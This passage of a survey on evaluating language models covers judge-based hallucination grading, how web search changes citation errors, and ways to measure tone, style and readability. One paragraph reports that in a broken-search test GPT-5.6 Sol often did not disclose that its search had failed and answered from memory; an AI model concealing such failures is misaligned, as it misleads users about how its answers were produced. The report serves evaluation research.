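This is almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the rejected claims are true. A measured rate as low as GPT-5.2's 0.8% shows that the judge seldom rejects true claims, but not how many false claims it accepted. If the judge missed half of the false claims, the real rate could be as high as 1.6%.

A judge is most likely to miss errors that it would make itself. Two models trained on similar text may learn the same false claim, and a judge that finds a claim plausible may search less carefully for evidence against it. OpenAI's grader is a model, and so is HalluHard's judge, GPT-5-mini, which also wrote many of HalluHard's questions. Searching the web reduces this problem but makes the judge dependent on what the web contains. If a judge had searched the web to check Google's description of *Encanto 2*, it might have found the same fan page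 and marked the film as real. A judge may also reject a true but obscure claim because it finds nothing to support it.

Claim-by-claim marking, like checking references, can't reveal what an answer leaves out. If a chatbot gives the English rule on voter ID without mentioning that it doesn't apply to every election in the United Kingdom, a judge can still find an official page that supports each sentence. Full Fact's markers caught such omissions because they compared the answer with one they had written beforehand.

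One way to improve a judge is to show it examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, which the company Vectara developed to check whether answers stick to the documents supplied with a question. FaithJudge gives the judge a collection of hallucinations that people have already marked. Vectara reports that these examples substantially improve the judge's grading. They should help most with errors that resemble them.

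### What search fixes, and what it adds

With web search, models can answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. GPT-5 Thinking got 95.1% of SimpleQA right this way, which is close to the highest score possible given the test's faulty questions. Search improves long answers less, because finding the right page is only part of writing one.

HalluHard's results for research questions separate the two parts.

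| Model | Reference failed | Source did not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, both models nearly stopped citing nonexistent sources or getting source details wrong. GPT-5.2 still cited sources that didn't support its claims about half the time. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because it preferred research papers, many of which were PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages, which it could read. A model that has seen only a paper's title and summary can still write a detailed sentence about the paper's results, and the citation makes that sentence look checked.

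Without search, many references were wrong, so clicking on a link was a good test. With search, 76% of Opus 4.5's failures on research questions and 88% of GPT-5.2's came with a sound reference, so a reader would have to open the source and find the passage to catch these errors.

Search made no clear difference in some subjects. With search, the failure rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 on programming. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but they count against the idea that search always helps.

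Search also causes errors that a model working from memory would not make. The model can repeat a satirical article or a fan's invention as fact, or rely on an outdated page. The search can also fail, and the model may not mention it. In OpenAI's Broken Search Tool test, GPT-5.6 Sol did not disclose that it could not search in 77.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. A user who saw that search was switched on would have had little reason to suspect that Sol was answering from memory.

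## How can tone and register be measured?

Tone has no correct answer to check against, so researchers compare a model's writing with writing by humans or other models, or ask readers which of two answers they prefer.

### Counting grammatical features

In a 1988 study of 23 registers, Biber counted features such as contractions, pronouns and passive verbs, and found which ones tend to occur together. One of the resulting scales runs from involved language, such as conversation, to informational language, such as academic prose. Programs can now count these features.

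Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used 66 such features to compare six models with people. They collected 12,000 human texts, including podcast transcripts, TV scripts, news and academic papers, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave each model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the output with the second passage.

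The table shows some of the largest differences for GPT-4o, with invented examples.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | Amundsen reached the Pole, *beating* Scott | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | *That he took dogs* proved decisive | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | the *establishment* of food depots | 2.1 times |
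| Phrasal coordination | *careful and patient* planning | 1.9 times |
| Passive with no agent | The flag *was planted* | about half |

The base versions of Llama 3 used these features at close to human rates, while the post-trained versions differed from people in many of the same ways as GPT-4o. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. This supports the view that odd tone comes mostly from post-training, although the models were tested on continuing a text, which favoured base models.

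Nieth and colleagues object to this kind of test because the opening passage already contains the patterns a model needs to copy. They instead described a situation, such as a conversation between particular people, and the model had to infer the register. Even with up to three human examples in the prompt, no model came within the range of normal human variation. The ranking also changed with the register, which a single score for "human-like writing" would hide. Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, fiction and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and how-to articles.

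More recent studies of other kinds of writing have found similar differences. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with models had about 50% fewer pronouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that "I", contractions and words like "well" and "anyway" were among the features that distinguished student reports written before these models arrived.

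Writing can differ a lot from human text and still be good. GPT-4o, for example, uses the passive less often than people do, which many editors would welcome. Nieth and colleagues also warn that the most human-like texts may not be fluent, correct or convincing. A model that perfectly matched the average news article would still sound wrong in a text message to a friend.

Human writing also varies from person to person and from one page to the next. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore measures the gap between model and human text relative to the usual difference between two consecutive passages of human writing. A model can also fail by being too uniform, with every text close to the human average. Nieth and colleagues found less variation among the models' texts than among people's in four of the five registers.

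### Counting words and phrases

Suppose a model uses a phrase 40 times per million words and people use it twice. The overuse ratio is 20, but the phrase would appear in only about one in every 50 answers of 500 words, so someone who read a few answers would probably not notice it. If the model used a common word 4,000 times per million words and people used it 2,000 times, the ratio would be only 2, but each answer would contain an average of one extra use.

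*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) compares the share of biomedical abstracts containing each word in 2024, *p*, with the share expected from the trend in 2021 and 2022, *q*. The excess ratio is *p*/*q*, and the excess gap is *p* − *q*. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" had a much smaller ratio but a gap of 5.2 percentage points, which suggests that at least 5.2% of abstracts had been processed with a language model. Combining many such words raised this minimum estimate to 13.5%.

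Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved on this estimate. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33%. A model can't add "these" to an abstract that would have contained it anyway, so the extra 17 points must come from the other 67%. If β is the share of abstracts edited by a model, then

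β ≥ (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 25%

The estimate for that month reached 89% when it was based on a large set of words and the full text of papers. It assumes that nearly every edited paper contains at least one of the words, and that people's own vocabulary continued its earlier trend. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may copy words they see in model text, or avoid words that have become known as signs of AI.

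These figures measure how far models' vocabulary has spread, not how odd any one model sounds. They also depend on word lists that go out of date. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) shows that "delve" fell from 0.3% of abstracts in one publisher's journals in 2024 to 0.1% in 2025, while "enhance" rose from 8.9% to 11.6%. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar turnover in Korean that coincided with new generations of models. A Korean verb meaning "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of abstracts in 2026, compared with an expected 5.3%. Anyone who tested a new model only for "delve" might wrongly conclude that its writing had become natural.

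*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model with human text to find that model's habits. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people did, and "heart hammered ribs", a phrase with its small words removed, 1,192 times as often. Some models used the pattern "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people did.

The largest of these ratios are the least informative. "Elara" is so rare in human text that a few more human uses could change its ratio enormously. For single words, the researchers also compared the models' fiction with word frequencies in general language. "Stammered" is presumably more common in human novels than in general language too, so its ratio of 2,043 is partly due to the difference between fiction and general language.

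One strange text can also distort a ratio. Llama 3 8B seemed to use "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, but Reinhart and colleagues traced this largely to a single text that repeated the name 308 times. Counting how many texts contain a word avoids this. By that measure, GPT-4o does have a habit of using "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its texts.

Raw counts are even harder to interpret. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted "one of the most" 2,787 times in text by models and 870 times in text by people. The phrase is 3.2 times as frequent in the models' text only if the two collections are the same length.

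A developer can also improve a phrase score without making the writing more varied. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to avoid thousands of listed words and phrases, which cut the frequency of those words and phrases by 83% to 92%. But across the models they trained this way, vocabulary variety stayed at 95% to 102% of its original level.

The human text used for comparison is also a problem. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that language models are making people's writing styles more similar, based on an analysis of more than 880,000 texts. New human text may therefore contain models' habits, which would make those habits look normal. Nieth and colleagues used only human text from before ChatGPT's release, but such collections will gradually stop reflecting how people write.

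### Identifying the model

Another way to measure style is to test whether a program can identify which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing.

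The researchers then altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier for each version.

| Version of the answers | Right model named |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Reworded by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
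| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

A model's word choice is usually enough to identify it, even with the grammar destroyed. But the translation result shows that the habits aren't only in the words, since none of the original English survives. Sun and colleagues conclude that models also differ in what they say. For example, GPT-4o tended to give detailed explanations, while Claude kept to the main points. That seems right, although a translation can preserve headings and lists, and formatting alone was enough to identify the model 73.1% of the time.

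Post-training makes models easier to tell apart, but base models already differ. Among four smaller models, a classifier identified the post-trained versions 96.3% of the time and the base versions 87.3%. With only the formatting visible, accuracy for the base models fell to 38.5%, compared with 25% by chance. Formatting habits therefore seem to come mostly from post-training, while some differences in wording exist before it.

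Sun and colleagues also showed that models can inherit style from training data. They fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, and a classifier could then tell them apart only 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5%. When they fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another copy on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. This is much better evidence of inheritance than finding the same lighthouse keeper in several companies' stories, because the researchers controlled the training data.

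However, a classifier only measures how distinctive a model is. A model with unusually clear prose would be easy to identify, and a bad habit that every model shared would not help the classifier tell them apart.

### Asking people whether text is "slop"

For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes text "slop", a popular term for low-quality AI writing. The researchers turned the answers into seven categories: density, relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, judged each text as a whole, and marked passages with problems.

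The editors barely agreed on the overall verdicts. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two editors each labelled 35% of texts as slop at random, they would agree on about 55% of them (0.35² + 0.65²). Kappa is 0 at that level of agreement and 1 when agreement is perfect. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11.

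The editors agreed much better about where the problems were. Depending on the pair, between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages the other marked. Texts with more marked passages were also more likely to be called slop. The editors may therefore have noticed similar faults but had different thresholds for calling a whole text slop. Asking editors to mark the faulty passages would be more useful than asking them for a score out of ten.

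In news articles, problems with tone, coherence and relevance predicted a verdict of slop, while in short answers the best predictors were factual errors and poor structure. "Slop" combines accuracy and style, so a developer can't tell from a high slop score which of them to fix.

Models did no better as judges. GPT-5 called 8% of texts slop, compared with 34% for people, and its kappa with the human verdicts was 0.01. The editors hardly agreed with one another either, so these results don't prove that GPT-5 is a poor judge of slop. But its verdicts can't replace theirs, and it was also poor at finding the passages they had marked.

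A single overall rating can hide errors too. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The researchers proposed rating accuracy separately from other qualities. This made model judges significantly better at assessing accuracy but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

### Separating style from votes

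Chatbot Arena, a public site, shows people answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. Its rankings use a statistical model in which each language model has a strength, *s*. Without any adjustment for style, the odds that model A beats model B depend only on the difference in strength:

log(odds that A wins) = *s*_A − *s*_B

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, wanted to know why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. They added the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the equation. In simplified form, it becomes

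log(odds that A wins) = *s*_A − *s*_B + *w* × (difference in length) + *v* × (difference in formatting)

A regression estimates the strengths and the weights *w* and *v* together from all the votes. It can separate them because a model's answers vary. If model A wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes some of A's success to length.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, so its log odds of winning are 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 means A would be expected to win only 53% of the time if both models' answers had the same length and formatting.

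The ranking changed when Li and colleagues made this adjustment. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later also adjusted for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* uses a similar method for a rival ranking and also adjusts for loading time, since people may prefer an answer that appears sooner. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied the idea to a benchmark with an automatic judge, and the adjusted scores agreed better with Chatbot Arena's.

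These adjustments work only to the extent that style and quality are separate. Arena acknowledges that positive answers may also tend to be better, in which case adjusting for positivity would remove some real quality. The same applies to length, since an answer may be longer because it explains a false premise. The simplified equation also has a single weight for formatting, which can reflect only the average effect over everything people ask, even though a numbered list helps in a recipe and is out of place in a letter of condolence.

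### Measuring whether prose is too compressed

The main complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra's writing was that readers could not follow it. None of the measures so far tests that directly. Readability formulas seem designed for the purpose, but they can give exactly the wrong result. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

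Here are two invented reports of the same repair:

- "Auth shim dead; swapped seam, gate green."
- "The login adapter had stopped working, so I replaced it, and all the automatic tests now pass."

The "auth shim" report has seven words of one syllable each, so its grade is 2.73 + 11.8 − 15.59, or about −1, which implies that a child who had not started school could read it. The version about the login adapter has 17 words and 25 syllables, which gives a grade of about 8. The formula measures the length of words and sentences, so the missing connections and unexplained shorthand that people complained about make a text score as easier to read.

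Even when a readability formula works as intended, a text that scores as easy to read can be poor. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* cites a finding that ChatGPT wrote medical abstracts that were more readable than the originals but worse overall.

Lexical density, the share of words that carry content rather than grammar, would at least distinguish the two reports. It is 100% for the "auth shim" report and about half for the other. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that models' paraphrases of scientific writing had denser wording and more complex sentences than the originals. But no single density is ideal for all text. The experts whom Shaib and colleagues surveyed complained of the opposite fault, too little substance for the text's length, and an engineer may want a status log to be as dense as possible.

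A comprehension test measures the problem more directly. Researchers could give some readers a model's original report and others a fuller version with the same facts, then ask both groups what was broken, what changed and what remains to be done. They could also test a third version that keeps the terse sentences but defines the abbreviations. If that version removed most of the misunderstandings, the main problem would be undefined abbreviations rather than brevity.

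The questions should come from the log of the work, not from the report. Otherwise readers could answer every question correctly even if the model had left out a failed database connection. The results should also separate facts that readers misunderstood from facts missing from the report, because clearer prose would fix only the misunderstandings.

An even better test is to ask readers to make a decision based on what they read. After reading a report on a repaired payment system, they could decide whether to switch the system on, and the researchers would record whether the decision was right and how long it took. This would show whether readers spend the time saved by a shorter report working out what it means. If 80% of readers decided correctly with the fuller version and 60% with the compressed one, a study would need about 80 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting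 the difference.

The choice of readers matters as much as their number. An engineer who has followed the repair all day may understand "gate green" and find the fuller version tedious, while a manager who opens the report the next morning may not understand it at all. Testers should therefore report results for each group separately, because an average could make a report look acceptable when half of its intended readers can't use it.
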